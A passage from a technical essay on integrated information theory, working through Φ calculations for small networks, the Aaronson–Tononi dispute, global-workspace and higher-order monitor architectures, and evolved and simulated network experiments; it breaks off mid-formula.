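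Some of these networks would have a φs of zero under the present theory. One is the 3.75-bit network, because it includes two "source" gates that have no inputs. Another is a one-way chain of four elements, which scored 10 bits in 2004. The old optimised networks are therefore a poor guide to the exact wiring that a high-scoring system needs.

### Fewer connections, more concepts

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi introduced IIT 3.0 in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014). In this version, Φ depends on the causal roles of a system's subsets as well as on the whole. They called a subset with its own irreducible cause and effect a "concept", which corresponds roughly to a distinction in IIT 4.0.

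The modular network had three COPY gates and three AND gates, arranged in three pairs. The pairs were interconnected and the whole network was integrated, but each pair had a higher Φ than the whole. The network therefore split into three complexes with two concepts each.

The uniform network had five OR gates, each with inputs from all five. Every gate's state implied the same thing about the network's past and future, so the five gates gave five identical concepts, and combining them added nothing. The network formed a single complex, but its Φ was low.

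In the specialised network, each of five gates fired if most of its inputs did. Each gate had a different set of three inputs and three outputs. This network had a high Φ and 30 of the 31 possible concepts, missing only the one for all five gates together. It had 15 connections, against 25 in the OR network, so the gain didn't come from extra wiring, but the comparison isn't clean because the type of gate changed along with the wiring.

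### Five networks of six units

Albantakis and colleagues made a more controlled comparison for IIT 4.0, using five networks that differ only in how their units are connected. Each network has six ON/OFF units that follow the same rule and receive the same total input weight as the four-unit examples in the previous section, but with slightly less noise. In every network, unit A is ON and the others are OFF.

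| Wiring | Complexes | Structure within them |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, with A linked to all the others | A with B, and four single units | Very little |
| Three strong pairs with weak links between them | The three pairs | Two or three distinctions and at most five relations each |
| Directed cycle, in which each unit copies the one before | All six units | Φ of 7.65 |
| Specialised lattice | All six units | 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations, Φ of 11,452 |
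| Altered lattice | A, B, E and F, and a minor complex of C and D | Φ excludes anything that spans all six units |

In the bottleneck network, the other units all have much the same inputs and outputs. The network's current state could have had many causes and could have many effects, so the probability of any particular one falls as the set of units grows, and only small sets keep a high φs. The network of weakly linked pairs splits at the weak links into separate pairs. Each pair is too small to have much structure, since two units can have at most three distinctions, one for each unit and one for the pair.

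The altered lattice shows that specialised units can communicate well and still not all belong to one complex. All six units together have a φs of 0.15, but the subset A, B, E and F has 0.27, so exclusion rules out the six-unit system as a complex. Albantakis and colleagues point out that, to an outside observer, the network still behaves as an integrated whole and could perform complex functions.

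### Why the cycle scores 7.65 and the lattice 11,452

The cycle's φs can be calculated by hand. With these settings, each unit copies its predecessor correctly with probability 0.982, and all six do so with probability 0.982<sup>6</sup>, or 0.897. The minimum partition cuts two actual connections, leaving each of the two receiving units with a 50% chance of being in the right state. So φs is 0.897 × 2 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.982/0.5), or about 1.75 (Albantakis and colleagues give 1.74). The ceiling from the 2026 revision would reduce it to about 0.16, because the next state is so predictable.

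To calculate Φ, you first look for distinctions. For each subset of units, you find the cause and the effect within the system that have the highest integrated information, which you measure by cutting the links between the subset and the units that affected it or that it affects. The smaller of the two values is φ<sub>d</sub>, the integrated information of the distinction. The cause and effect must also agree with the states that the system as a whole specifies.

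In the cycle, each single unit passes this test. Its cause is the unit before it, its effect is the unit after it, and its φ<sub>d</sub> is 0.982 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.982/0.5), or 0.956. No larger subset passes. For example, A and B together affect B and C, but only because A affects B and B affects C, so cutting the pair into those two effects loses nothing. The cycle therefore has six distinctions out of a possible 63.

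Relations come next. Two or more distinctions are related if their causes or effects include the same unit in the same state. The integrated information of a relation is

$$\varphi_r = \min_d\left(o \times \frac{\varphi_d}{n_d}\right)$$

Here *o* is the number of units on which the distinctions overlap, and *n*<sub>d</sub> is the number of different units in the cause and effect of distinction *d*. The formula spreads each distinction's φ<sub>d</sub> evenly over its units, counts the share that falls on the overlap, and takes the lowest result among the related distinctions.

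Every unit in the cycle is the effect of one neighbour and the cause of the other, so there are six possible overlaps. Two of them fail because A is ON and the rest are OFF. Unit B, for instance, should be ON as an effect of A but OFF as a cause of C. That leaves four relations, each covering one of a distinction's two units and so worth 0.956/2, or 0.478. The total is

$$\Phi = 6 \times 0.956 + 4 \times 0.478 \approx 7.65$$

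The lattice differs because its units have partly overlapping inputs and outputs. Suppose units A and B are both OFF and each connects to C with a weight of 0.5. Together they keep C OFF with probability 0.982. Replacing B's signal with noise lowers that probability to 0.741, a loss of 0.40 ibits. The pair therefore has an effect that doesn't reduce to the separate effects of A and B, and it counts as a distinction if it also has an irreducible cause. In the lattice, 27 of the 63 subsets qualify.

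When units all have the same inputs, as the five OR gates do, combining them reveals nothing new about the past. The inputs in a lattice must overlap enough for units to act jointly but differ enough for each combination of units to have its own causes and effects.

The number of relations then grows very quickly. If 20 distinctions all include one unit in the same state, any two or more of them are related, which already gives 1,048,555 relations. Nearly all of the lattice's Φ comes from relations, though each adds less than 0.008 ibits on average. Φ is therefore sensitive to how many distinctions overlap, while φs may not reflect this at all. The four-unit lattice inside the altered network has a φs of only 0.27, less than a sixth of the cycle's 1.74.

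Structural modularity therefore lowers Φ, because weak links between groups break the system into small complexes. Specialisation does not have this effect, since differences between units increase the number of distinctions. But "specialised" here means only that a unit responds to its own combination of inputs, and no unit or group in these networks does a job like recognising faces. The lattice removes one reason to think that functional modules must lower Φ, but it doesn't contain functional modules of the kind a workspace needs.

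### How firm the numbers are

In an earlier preprint, Albantakis and colleagues gave the lattice 24 distinctions, more than 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747. They raised the Φ by 70% in the journal version, while the cycle's score stayed the same. The number of relations grows so quickly with the number of distinctions that three more distinctions make a big difference to Φ.

The preprint and the journal version even report opposite effects of turning OFF one active unit in a five-unit network with a φs of 1.1. Φ rises in the preprint and falls in the journal version. The lattice's huge lead over the cycle would survive changes of this size, but a difference between two similar designs might not.

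Φ also depends on the network's state. If all six units in the cycle were OFF, all six overlaps would count and Φ would be 8.61 instead of 7.65, with no change in the wiring or φs. A silent unit still contributes because it could have fired. In the journal version of the five-unit example, Albantakis and colleagues also disable the silent unit, so that it can't change state. The complex shrinks to four units and its Φ drops from 22.26 to 3.35. A comparison of architectures should cover many states, but the six-unit networks appear in only one.

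The networks are also hand-picked. Albantakis and colleagues describe their evidence for lattices as preliminary, and a single favourable lattice doesn't show how often specialised wiring produces a large complex. Their altered lattice suggests that such wiring may not produce one. The examples also go from weakly linked pairs straight to a lattice, with no networks in which the links get gradually stronger, so they don't show when the pairs would merge.

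Three modules of two units each also leave little room for internal processing, let alone a workspace and a monitor. In a larger system, each module could have a rich structure of its own, which might make it either more useful to the whole or a stronger competitor to it. Balduzzi and Tononi couldn't extend their search beyond a few elements because larger networks required too much computation.

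### Simple grids with high scores

These networks show how to raise integrated information, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) that a high score doesn't indicate consciousness.

Aaronson's example takes a list of *n* numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at *n* points. The list 2, 0, 1 stands for 2 + *x*². Its values at 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 6 and 11, so the new list is 3, 6, 11. Changing the first number from 2 to 3 changes all three results. The calculation keeps only remainders after division by a large prime *p*, so each number can hold log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits.

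However you divide the list, the new values in each part depend on the old values in the other as much as they possibly could. Aaronson uses an older definition of Φ, similar to the one from 2004, and on that definition every cut ties for the minimum. To break the tie, Aaronson calculates only half of the values and lists each one twice. Then

$$\Phi = \frac{n}{2}\log_2 p$$

which is half of all the information the system can hold. Oddly, this trick produces a high Φ by making the system less integrated, and Aaronson takes that as a sign that the measure isn't robust.

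The error-correcting codes in CDs and DVDs use this kind of calculation. A system that performed it on a long enough list would have a higher Φ than any plausible value for a human brain, even though it only evaluates a polynomial.

Aaronson uses an expander graph to address the concern that a physical circuit, built from many small gates with only a few connections each, might have fault lines. An expander graph is a sparse network in which every group of gates, up to a certain size, sends wires to a larger group. Three wires per gate can be enough. XOR gates connected this way should have a high Φ, although Aaronson doesn't work out a complete example. He also finds it plausible that ordinary electronic devices score lower than brains because they tend to be highly modular. The dispute is about whether a high Φ is sufficient for consciousness, and both sides can agree that modules lower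 Φ.

Tononi sent a 14-page reply, which Aaronson quotes at length in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. In the reply, Tononi accepts the conclusion that a large network of XOR gates would be conscious. He adds that the network doesn't need to be an expander, because an ordinary square grid would also be conscious.

Tononi argues that a theory of consciousness should be judged by established facts, not by intuitions about grids. For example, removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, even though it has about 69 billion neurons and the cortex has 16 billion. IIT can explain this by the lack of sideways connections between the cerebellum's modules. Tononi also tries to make the idea of a conscious grid seem less strange. When you look at a blank wall, you are immediately aware of a huge number of locations and of how near or far they are from one another. Something physical must account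 for that structure, and Tononi thinks a grid's causal relationships are suited to doing so.

Aaronson replies that we need clear cases before we can test any definition. If a new thermometer shows that boiling water is colder than ice, the thermometer is wrong. He thinks one such clear case is that a grid of XOR gates isn't conscious. A line of gates raises another problem, because its Φ stays tiny however long it gets. Looking at a rope also gives you an experience of ordered locations, so it isn't obvious why a grid should be conscious and a line shouldn't.

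Aaronson's sharpest reply is that losing the cerebellum may leave the patient's own consciousness intact, but this can't rule out a separate consciousness in the cerebellum itself. Tononi relies on common sense to dismiss that possibility and then rejects common sense about the grid. The evidence from patients still supports the narrower claim that the cerebellum contributes little to the consciousness people can report, but it can't show that a high Φ is always enough for consciousness.

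Under the 2026 revision, a perfectly reliable XOR grid has a φs of zero, but real gates are never perfectly reliable, and a little noise would make the grid's φs positive again. The revision's new ceiling would keep that φs low, but it would not keep the grid's Φ low.

The one-bit limit applies when every unit receives the same inputs. The grid avoids it, even though all its gates follow the same rule, because each gate has its own set of neighbours. This makes the grid "specialised" in IIT's thin sense, although it has no division of labour. A designer who aims only for a high Φ could therefore end up with a system that has no processors, workspace or monitor.

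## What the calculation implies for workspace hubs and higher-order monitors

Published workspace models have the division of labour that a grid of XOR gates lacks, but nobody designed them to have a high φs, and they are too large for an exact calculation. We can still learn something about their φs from their wiring, because some of the rules behind φs depend only on which units connect to which.

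### The wiring of two workspace models

Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, describes a network of almost 40,000 artificial neurons that controls a simulated robot. The robot stands among a green, a red and a blue cylinder and can see only the one in front of it. One route through the network leads from the camera to the motors and produces immediate reactions. This route forms a loop only through the outside world, when the robot's movement changes the camera's view.

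A second loop lies inside the network. The workspace sends its content to three areas, and each passes a signal to a partner area that has learned what the robot would see after a particular action. The partner areas compete, and the winner's pattern goes back to the workspace. Signals travel around this loop in one direction, but every stage can eventually influence every other.

For example, the robot faces the green cylinder, and its first reaction is to turn right. The network holds that action back while the workspace broadcasts the image of the green cylinder. One partner area responds with an image of the red cylinder, which the robot would see if it turned right. When this image enters the workspace, it activates "punish" neurons, and turning right loses priority. The network then rehearses turning left, which leads to the blue cylinder and activates "reward" neurons, so the robot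 turns left.

*A computational model of a global neuronal workspace with stochastic connections* (Connor and Shanahan, 2010) uses more realistic neurons that fire in spikes. Its workspace has 1,600 neurons, 1,280 excitatory and 320 inhibitory. Three specialists have 2,048 neurons each. The specialists communicate only through the workspace, except that two specialists competing to answer the same input also inhibit each other.

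| Connection | Direction | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace to specialist | One-way, to 256 input neurons | One-to-one |
| Specialist to workspace | One-way, from 256 output neurons | One-to-one |
| Among excitatory workspace neurons | One-way, around closed cycles of about five neurons | Each neuron excites one other |
| Between excitatory and inhibitory workspace neurons | Both ways between the two groups | Each inhibitory neuron has 200 inputs and 200 outputs |
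| Within a specialist | Both ways | Widespread, with strengths set by training |

The link between a specialist and the workspace is therefore reciprocal, even though each individual connection is one-way. This is enough to avoid the φs of zero that any system without two-way influence automatically has. Inside the workspace, the excitatory neurons form about 256 cycles with no direct connections between them, so without the inhibitory neurons the workspace on its own would have a φs of zero.

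Each specialist has only about 512 connections to and from the workspace, out of 23.3 million possible connections between its neurons and the 5,696 neurons outside it. If we treat the neurons as ON/OFF units with no memory, the number of severed connections limits how much a cut can destroy, so cutting off a specialist can destroy at most 0.002% of the maximum possible for a cut of that kind. By comparison, cutting the outputs of a typical excitatory workspace neuron severs about 51 of 7,743 possible connections, or 0.7%.

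These figures make a specialist's boundary a strong candidate for the minimum partition, but they don't prove that the partition falls there, because they are limits on the losses rather than the actual losses. The real calculation would be harder, because the model's neurons have continuous voltages and their signals take several milliseconds to arrive.

Workspace theory doesn't require such narrow boundaries. In most of the visual areas of Shanahan's robot, each neuron has 32 inputs from every area that sends it signals, whereas Connor and Shanahan use one.

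### How wide a workspace has to be

A small illustrative example, not taken from a published model, shows how the width of the workspace matters. Suppose there are three modules of four binary units each, and the units within a module all connect to one another. The modules communicate only through a workspace of *w* units. Each workspace unit has connections to and from every other workspace unit and every module unit.

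Cutting off one module severs 8*w* actual connections, because each of its four units has *w* connections to the workspace and *w* back. The number of possible connections is 8(8 + *w*), because there are 8 + *w* units outside the module. Since a cut can't destroy more than 1 ibit for each actual connection it severs, its normalised loss is at most

$$\frac{8w}{8(8+w)} = \frac{w}{8+w}$$

The limit is four times lower if each workspace unit connects to only one unit in each module.

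| Workspace units | Limit with connections to every module unit | Limit with connections to one unit per module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 | 1/36 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

A single workspace unit therefore leaves a potentially severe fault line around each module, and a wider workspace makes it less severe. The limit reaches one half when the workspace has as many units as the other two modules combined. With *k* modules of *m* units each and a workspace of *w* units, the limit is *w*/((*k* − 1)*m* + *w*), so ten modules of 100 units would need a workspace of 900 units to reach one half. Large networks are usually sparse, so almost any cut through them has a low limit. A low limit at a module's boundary matters only if the boundary is much weaker than the other places where you could cut.

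Direct connections between modules also help. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), which argues from workspace theory, contrasts a workspace with a "pairwise" architecture, in which modules communicate directly instead of pooling their information. A system could have some of both. In the example with four workspace units, suppose every module unit also has a two-way connection to one unit in each of the other modules. Cutting off a module then severs 48 of 96 possible connections, so the limit rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Doubling the workspace to eight units would give the same limit.

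We can't identify the complex from an upper limit alone. Each module in the example is fully connected inside, so no cut within it has a limit below 1. A module, the workspace, or the whole system could therefore have the highest φs. Which one does depends on the strength of the connections, the noise, and how each unit responds to its inputs.

The example doesn't put a useful limit on φs itself either. For the 13-unit system with one workspace unit, the connection count allows a φs of up to about 17 ibits, but the 2026 revision already keeps every 13-unit system below about 2.4 ibits.

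### Limited capacity without a narrow hub

Workspace theories say that only a little information can be conscious at once, but they don't set the number of units in the hub. *A Case for AI Consciousness* describes this limited capacity as a bottleneck that makes selective attention necessary. Chandaria and colleagues say that workspace theory would require a conscious AI system to have a central, competitive hub that broadcasts information globally. These requirements are about how much the hub holds and what it does, so a hub with many units could still meet them.

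In Connor and Shanahan's workspace, each content is a pattern of activity in 37 cycles, or at most 185 of the 1,280 excitatory neurons. When total activity rises, the inhibitory neurons become more active and suppress neurons throughout the workspace. This keeps the number of contents low even though most of the workspace is silent. The silent neurons can still count towards integrated information, as silent units do in the small networks.

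Two contents competing for the workspace can end up sharing it. When Connor and Shanahan presented two contents as single pulses, 280 milliseconds apart, the two often shared the workspace about equally. When they repeated the pulses every 10 milliseconds for 160 milliseconds, the second content consistently won. A specialist would probably send something more like the repeated signal. *The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology* (2017) also uses competition for the workspace to explain binocular rivalry, in which a person shown a different image in each eye sees them alternate.

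Competition may reduce integrated information in another way, by erasing differences between past states. Suppose a workspace of four binary units always settles into one of four patterns, and each pattern can follow from four of the 16 possible previous states. The present pattern then leaves four equally likely pasts, so the intrinsic cause information is

$$\frac{1}{4}\log_2\frac{1}{4/16} = 0.5 \text{ ibits}$$

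If every present state had only one possible predecessor, the value would be 4 ibits. A strict winner-takes-all rule therefore loses a lot of information even in a wide workspace. Softer competition that leaves traces of the losing content, as in Connor and Shanahan's model, should lose less, although they didn't measure this.

### Identical copies and different receivers

Broadcasting can create degeneracy too. If the workspace sends the same signal to a hundred receivers that merely copy it, the copies after the first add no information about the past. In the six-unit bottleneck network from Albantakis and colleagues, similar redundancy around the hub helped keep the complex small.

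A system with one workspace unit, W, and three receivers shows the effect. At each step, W turns ON if an odd number of receivers were ON. In the first version, all three receivers copy W. If all four units are now ON, W must have been ON before, and either one or three receivers must have been ON, which leaves four possible pasts. The intrinsic cause information is again 0.5 ibits.

In the second version, each receiver turns ON if either W or the receiver itself was ON, but not both. The same present state now has only one possible past, in which W was OFF and all the receivers were ON, so the intrinsic cause information is 4 ibits. The second version keeps its advantage even if every unit breaks its rule a tenth of the time, with 2.23 ibits against 0.41 for the first. These values measure information before any cut, not φs, but they show how much that information depends on the way receivers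 respond to the broadcast.

Real specialists would presumably respond differently to the same broadcast, since they do different jobs. When Shanahan's workspace broadcasts the green cylinder, one area responds with a red cylinder and another with a blue one. An area can also go quiet when the broadcast is unlike anything it has learned. In Connor and Shanahan's model, each specialist's input neurons receive a one-to-one copy of the workspace's pattern, and its trained connections then turn that copy into a different output pattern.

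The workspace itself is harder to reconcile with IIT. Connor and Shanahan keep its excitatory cycles separate so that a content can travel through it unchanged, since connections between cycles would make one pattern blur into another. But separate cycles of neurons that pass on the same signal are poorly suited to producing integrated information. Neurons that combine signals from several cycles would suit IIT better, but they would make the broadcast less faithful.

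Workspace theorists differ on how much the workspace should do. Shanahan compares it to the infrastructure of a communications network and says it shouldn't be thought of as a unit that stores or processes information. *A Case for AI Consciousness* says the workspace processes information before broadcasting it, which allows for more units that combine their inputs. Connor and Shanahan suggest that the right balance of excitation and inhibition might prevent blurring without strictly separate connections. They add that the neurons with long-range connections needn't form a distinct group. If either idea is right, a clear broadcast might not require a workspace made of parallel copies.

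### Monitors that only read and monitors that act back

If a monitor receives signals from the rest of the system but sends none back, any system that includes it has a φs of zero under the directional cuts of Marshall and colleagues. The monitored system can still be a complex on its own, but the monitor stays outside it, however accurate or detailed the monitor's representations are.

If the monitor also affects the units it monitors, it can belong to the complex, but one return connection probably won't be enough. Suppose a one-unit monitor is added to the example with eight workspace units, and it reads all 20 other units but sends a signal to only one. Cutting its outputs severs one of 20 possible connections, so the normalised loss is at most 1/20. The monitor would need about ten return connections to raise this limit to one half, which is the limit for cutting off a module.

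The feedback doesn't have to be active all the time. An alarm that isn't sounding can still contribute to φs, as long as the units it sends signals to would respond differently if it sounded.

The "punish" and "reward" neurons in Shanahan's robot have the right kind of loop. They respond to the content of the workspace, change the priority of an action, and can cause the network to load a new image into the workspace. But they evaluate imagined outcomes and don't represent the robot's own mental states, so most higher-order theorists wouldn't count them as higher-order monitors.

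Most higher-order theories don't clearly require feedback. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, propose that people's estimates of their own uncertainty come from a "read-out" of higher-order representations. A read-out can be one-way, though they also consider these representations important for learning, which would send some influence back. But as Barrett and colleagues explain, IIT uses the causal mechanisms that exist at present, so feedback that only changes connections gradually might not count.

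The looser the definition of a higher-order representation, the more easily a one-way system can have one. *Toward a universal theory of consciousness* points out that if any transformation of a first-order representation counts as higher-order, then every later layer of a deep neural network counts too. A network whose layers only pass signals forward could then contain many higher-order representations and still have a φs of zero.

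*Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* describes a more specific monitor that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has proposed. In his proposal, a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex judges whether activity in sensory areas is noise or a response to something real, and the sensory state becomes conscious if the mechanism judges it to be real. The mechanism can make this judgement without sending a signal back to the sensory areas, but it would need to send one to correct them. David Rosenthal doubts that a mental state's being conscious has any significant function and thinks it is probably a by-product, so his view gives no reason to require feedback.

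Stephen Fleming's theory comes closer to requiring it. Fleming (2019), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, starts from the idea that the brain builds a model of what might be causing its sensory input. Fleming adds a simple state, *A*, for whether anything is present at all. Below it is a state, *W*, for what the thing is, such as a left- or right-tilted pattern, and below that is the sensory input, *X*. The probability that something is present comes from adding up the evidence over all the things it could be:

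$$P(A\mid X) \propto P(A)\sum_W P(W\mid A)\,P(X\mid W)$$

You can calculate this in a single pass from the input upwards. But the model also works in the other direction, because "present" makes some perceptual states likely and "absent" rules them out. In predictive coding, one way of implementing such a model, higher levels send predictions down and lower levels send errors back up. A network built that way would have the reciprocal connections that IIT requires. But Fleming leaves the neural implementation open, so the theory doesn't settle whether the connections are reciprocal.

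Even with reciprocal connections, a monitor such as the awareness state would influence only some of the tasks performed by the states below it. Suppose the sensory evidence favours a left tilt over a right tilt by three to one. Lowering the prior probability that anything is present makes "absent" more likely but leaves the ratio of left to right at three to one, because both tilts require something to be present. This fits Fleming's prediction that inactivating the neurons behind the awareness state might leave people able to tell the tilts apart while reporting that they see nothing, as in a type of blindsight.

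IIT and some higher-order theories can conflict over whether a one-way monitor contributes to experience. Fleming and the psychologist Axel Cleeremans lead a project to test rival higher-order theories. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's description of the project, "sparse" versions hold that first-order and higher-order states jointly determine experience. Under IIT, a higher-order state outside the complex has no part in that experience. A system that satisfied both theories would therefore need its monitor inside the complex, though the higher-order theory alone might accept one outside it.

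### Is integrated information just efficient communication?

So far the calculation favours wide workspaces with varied receivers and suggests that narrow hubs are unlikely to score well. Hubs would do better under a different reading of IIT. In a 2022 article, Björn Merker, Kenneth Williford and David Rudrauf argued that Φ really measures how efficiently a network transfers information. If so, a good workspace should score well, since it is meant to make information available everywhere quickly.

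Velmans (2022), in *Functional theories can describe many features of conscious phenomenology*, finds their critique decisive. Velmans notes that information can flow efficiently through economies and transport systems without their seeming to have a unified consciousness, and that human minds do a lot of efficient, integrated processing unconsciously. Other researchers already use integrated information without reference to consciousness. Mediano (2021), in *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity*, applies it to coupled oscillators and cellular automata as a general measure of complexity.

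Tononi, Boly and colleagues (2022) reply in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured* that their account has "nothing to do with" information transfer. The calculation gives this some support. It takes into account what would happen if the units were in other states, so a system can have a positive φs while no message is passing through it.

You can also compare φs with a standard measure of efficiency. This is the average, over every ordered pair of units, of one divided by the number of steps on the shortest route from the first to the second. A network in which every unit connects directly to every other scores 1. The three modules of four units score 0.27 without a workspace. One workspace unit raises this to 0.69, because any two units are then at most two steps apart. Eight workspace units raise it only to 0.87. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first unit, when the limit on the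 normalised loss is still 1/9.

The published results for the six-unit networks from Albantakis and colleagues show a similar mismatch. In the bottleneck network, a signal can get from any unit to any other in at most two steps, so the efficiency is at least 0.67. In the directed cycle, a signal may need five steps, and the efficiency is 0.46. Yet only the cycle forms a complex of all six units.

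These comparisons count against a simple version of Merker, Williford and Rudrauf's claim that equates efficiency with short routes. They don't rule out a version that also considers how much distinct information the routes carry, since bottlenecks and identical copies would lower that amount too. If such a version succeeded, it would help anyone hoping to combine the theories by making it easier for a workspace to have a high Φ, but it would also weaken the reason for thinking that a high Φ has anything to do with consciousness.

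## Experiments with evolved, trained and simulated networks

Researchers can test whether integration helps a network perform a task by evolving networks for that task and measuring how integrated they become. They can also simulate networks of a hundred or more units, but must use proxy measures in place of φs. Two proxies can lead to opposite conclusions about modules.

### Breeding agents to cross a maze

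In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved simple simulated agents ("animats") to cross a maze made of a series of walls, each with one door at a random position. While an agent stands in a doorway, one of its sensors signals whether the next door lies to the right. The signal disappears when the agent steps out, so to navigate well, the agent has to remember the signal until it reaches the next door.

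Each agent has a brain of 12 ON/OFF units: six sensors, four internal units and two motor units. Its genome specifies the slightly noisy logic gates that connect them. Edlund and colleagues ran 64 separate evolutions, each with 50,000 generations of 300 agents, and gave the best navigators the most offspring. They changed the maze every 100 generations to keep agents from adapting to a single layout.

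Their Φ is close to the 2008 version. It measures how much more information the present state of the whole network carries about its previous state than the parts carry about theirs, when the network is divided at its weakest partition. They calculated it for the main complex, the subset of units with the highest Φ. Across the 64 runs, this Φ had a rank correlation of 0.94 with fitness, compared with 0.63 for the information passing from sensors to motors and 0.34 for the total information carried from one step to the next.

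Selection for navigation therefore raised Φ, although nobody selected for Φ itself. But Φ stayed low, almost always below 2 bits out of a possible 12, and the main complex usually contained only sensors and motors, and occasionally the memory unit as well.

Under the current theory, sensors shouldn't be in a complex, because the maze sets their states and no unit inside the brain affects them. Any set that includes them therefore has a φs of zero. Edlund and colleagues calculated Φ from recordings of agents moving through the maze. When a motor moves the agent, the sensors change, so some of the measured integration may have come from this loop through the outside world. The fittest agent, which reached 88% of the maximum score, had a largely feed-forward navigation circuit, with memory in units that feed back to themselves. An agent with a real loop between its memory and its motors reached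 74%.

*The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness* (Joshi, Tononi and Koch, 2013) repeated the experiment with 126 evolutions and found a looser relationship. The correlation was 0.79 when calculated in the original way, but within single lineages it averaged 0.69 and varied a lot. No agent at a given level of fitness had a Φ below a certain minimum, and that minimum rose with fitness. A near-optimal agent that the researchers designed by hand had a Φ of 1.68 bits, just above the minimum.

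Φ showed no sign of a ceiling below the theoretical maximum of 12 bits, so agents could have extra Φ that did not improve their score. This is not very surprising, because agents were not penalized for extra processing.

Joshi and colleagues also checked that selection was responsible by choosing parents at random after 45,000 generations, when the best agents scored 91%. Within 1,000 generations, the highest score had fallen to 0.03%, with a corresponding Φ of 0.12 bits.

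### Free wiring and costly wiring

Later experiments replaced the maze with falling blocks of different sizes, which agents had to catch or avoid. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014) also replaced the older Φ with the measures from IIT 3.0, including the number of concepts. Albantakis and Tononi summarise the results in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (2015). Harder tasks, which needed more memory, produced brains with more concepts and a higher Φ. Agents with a high Φ also outperformed agents with modular or feed-forward brains, because they fitted more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections.

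Integration was useful here because units were scarce. When a task requires more functions than a brain has internal units, each unit has to take part in several, which makes the functions hard to separate. A brain with plenty of spare units might not need to share them this way.

Agents didn't need integration to adapt perfectly either. For a follow-up experiment, Albantakis and Tononi selected agents that had all adapted perfectly to their environment within 30,000 generations, some with a Φ above zero and some modular ones with a Φ of exactly zero. Φ also varied with the environment. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (2020) compares agents that evolved in groups. Their Φ was highest in set-ups such as medium-sized groups, and significantly lower in two set-ups where an agent's success didn't depend on its interactions with others.

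A different selection pressure produces modules. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of a small artificial retina. Networks selected for performance alone stayed fairly non-modular. Adding a penalty for connections made them much more modular, and many developed a separate module for each half of the retina.

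These results don't contradict the agent studies. Clune and colleagues penalized every connection and used a task that divides neatly in two, so links between the halves had little benefit to offset the penalty. In the agent studies, connections carried no penalty (up to a maximum number per unit) and the networks had few units. A brain's wiring uses resources, and a brain must also combine information from many sources, so neither kind of experiment alone predicts what would evolve in a brain.

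Signals in the retina networks travel only forward, from the retina to the output, so φs is zero in both the modular and the non-modular networks. These networks therefore do not show that modules lower φs either.

### Rewiring a ring of oscillators

*Information integration in large brain networks* (Toker and Sommer, 2019) simulated networks of 100 oscillators, varying their modularity while holding the amount of wiring fixed. Each oscillator produces a noisy, rhythmic signal and tends to synchronize with the oscillators it connects to.

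They used a proxy called geometric integrated information, written Φ<sup>G</sup>. You fit a model that predicts the network's next state from its present state. Then you divide the network in two and fit the best model in which neither part can influence the other. Φ<sup>G</sup> is the difference between the two models. For signals with a normal distribution, it comes to

$$\Phi^G = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{|\Sigma_{\text{cut}}|}{|\Sigma_{\text{full}}|}$$

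Here |Σ<sub>full</sub>| measures the overall size of the full model's prediction errors, and |Σ<sub>cut</sub>| does the same for the divided model. If |Σ<sub>cut</sub>| is twice |Σ<sub>full</sub>|, Φ<sup>G</sup> is half a bit. As with φs, the result depends on finding the weakest cut, and cuts are compared after a correction that favours parts of similar size.

A network of 100 oscillators can be divided in two in about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> ways, so Toker and Sommer needed a shortcut. They treated the correlations between signals as a network and used a standard clustering method to look for two weakly connected parts. In networks of 14 or 16 oscillators, where they could check every division, the shortcut found the best one in 95 cases out of 100. In recordings from monkeys' brains, it found the best division for only 113 of 224 sets of 14 electrodes, although the errors in Φ<sup>G</sup>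 were tiny.

For the main experiment, they started with a ring in which each oscillator connects to its nearest neighbours, six on average. They then replaced local connections with random long-range ones at 19 rates, making 50 networks at each rate. All 950 networks had the same number of connections and the same coupling strength. Φ<sup>G</sup> had a correlation of −0.90 with the modularity score Q and 0.91 with global efficiency, which measures how short the routes through a network are.

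The ring does badly because cutting it into two arcs severs few connections, only 12 of 300 if every oscillator connects to three neighbours on each side. After complete rewiring, a random division into halves would sever about 150, and even a carefully chosen one would sever several times as many as in the ring.

This is the best evidence from larger networks that structural modularity lowers integration, but the ring has no real modules. All the oscillators' positions are equivalent, so the ring has no natural boundaries. Dividing it into ten arcs of ten oscillators still gives a Q of 0.70, because most connections are local. The experiment therefore compares local wiring with long-range wiring, and nothing in it corresponds to a visual processor or a memory system.

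Rewiring also lowers Q while raising efficiency, so the two correlations don't show which property matters. A workspace design would separate the two, since it keeps the modules and adds short routes between them. The ring experiment doesn't include such a network.

The shortcut might also exaggerate the trend. If it misses the weakest cut, it overestimates the network's integration, and that cut is probably harder to find in a random network than in one with obvious clusters. Toker and Sommer found that the shortcut almost always worked in small rings and small random networks, but nobody can check it in a network of 100 oscillators.

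### One modular network with many values

A fixed network can have very different amounts of integrated information depending on how its units behave. Mediano simulated 256 oscillators in eight communities of 32. Each oscillator connects to every other oscillator in its community with strength 0.6, and to each oscillator outside it with probability 1/8 and strength 0.4. The network's modularity (Q), weighted by connection strength, is about 0.50.

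The proxy here, Φ<sup>R</sup>, starts from mutual information, written *I*, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For a network *X* with parts *M*<sup>1</sup> and *M*<sup>2</sup>, and a time interval τ, the value for a given cut is

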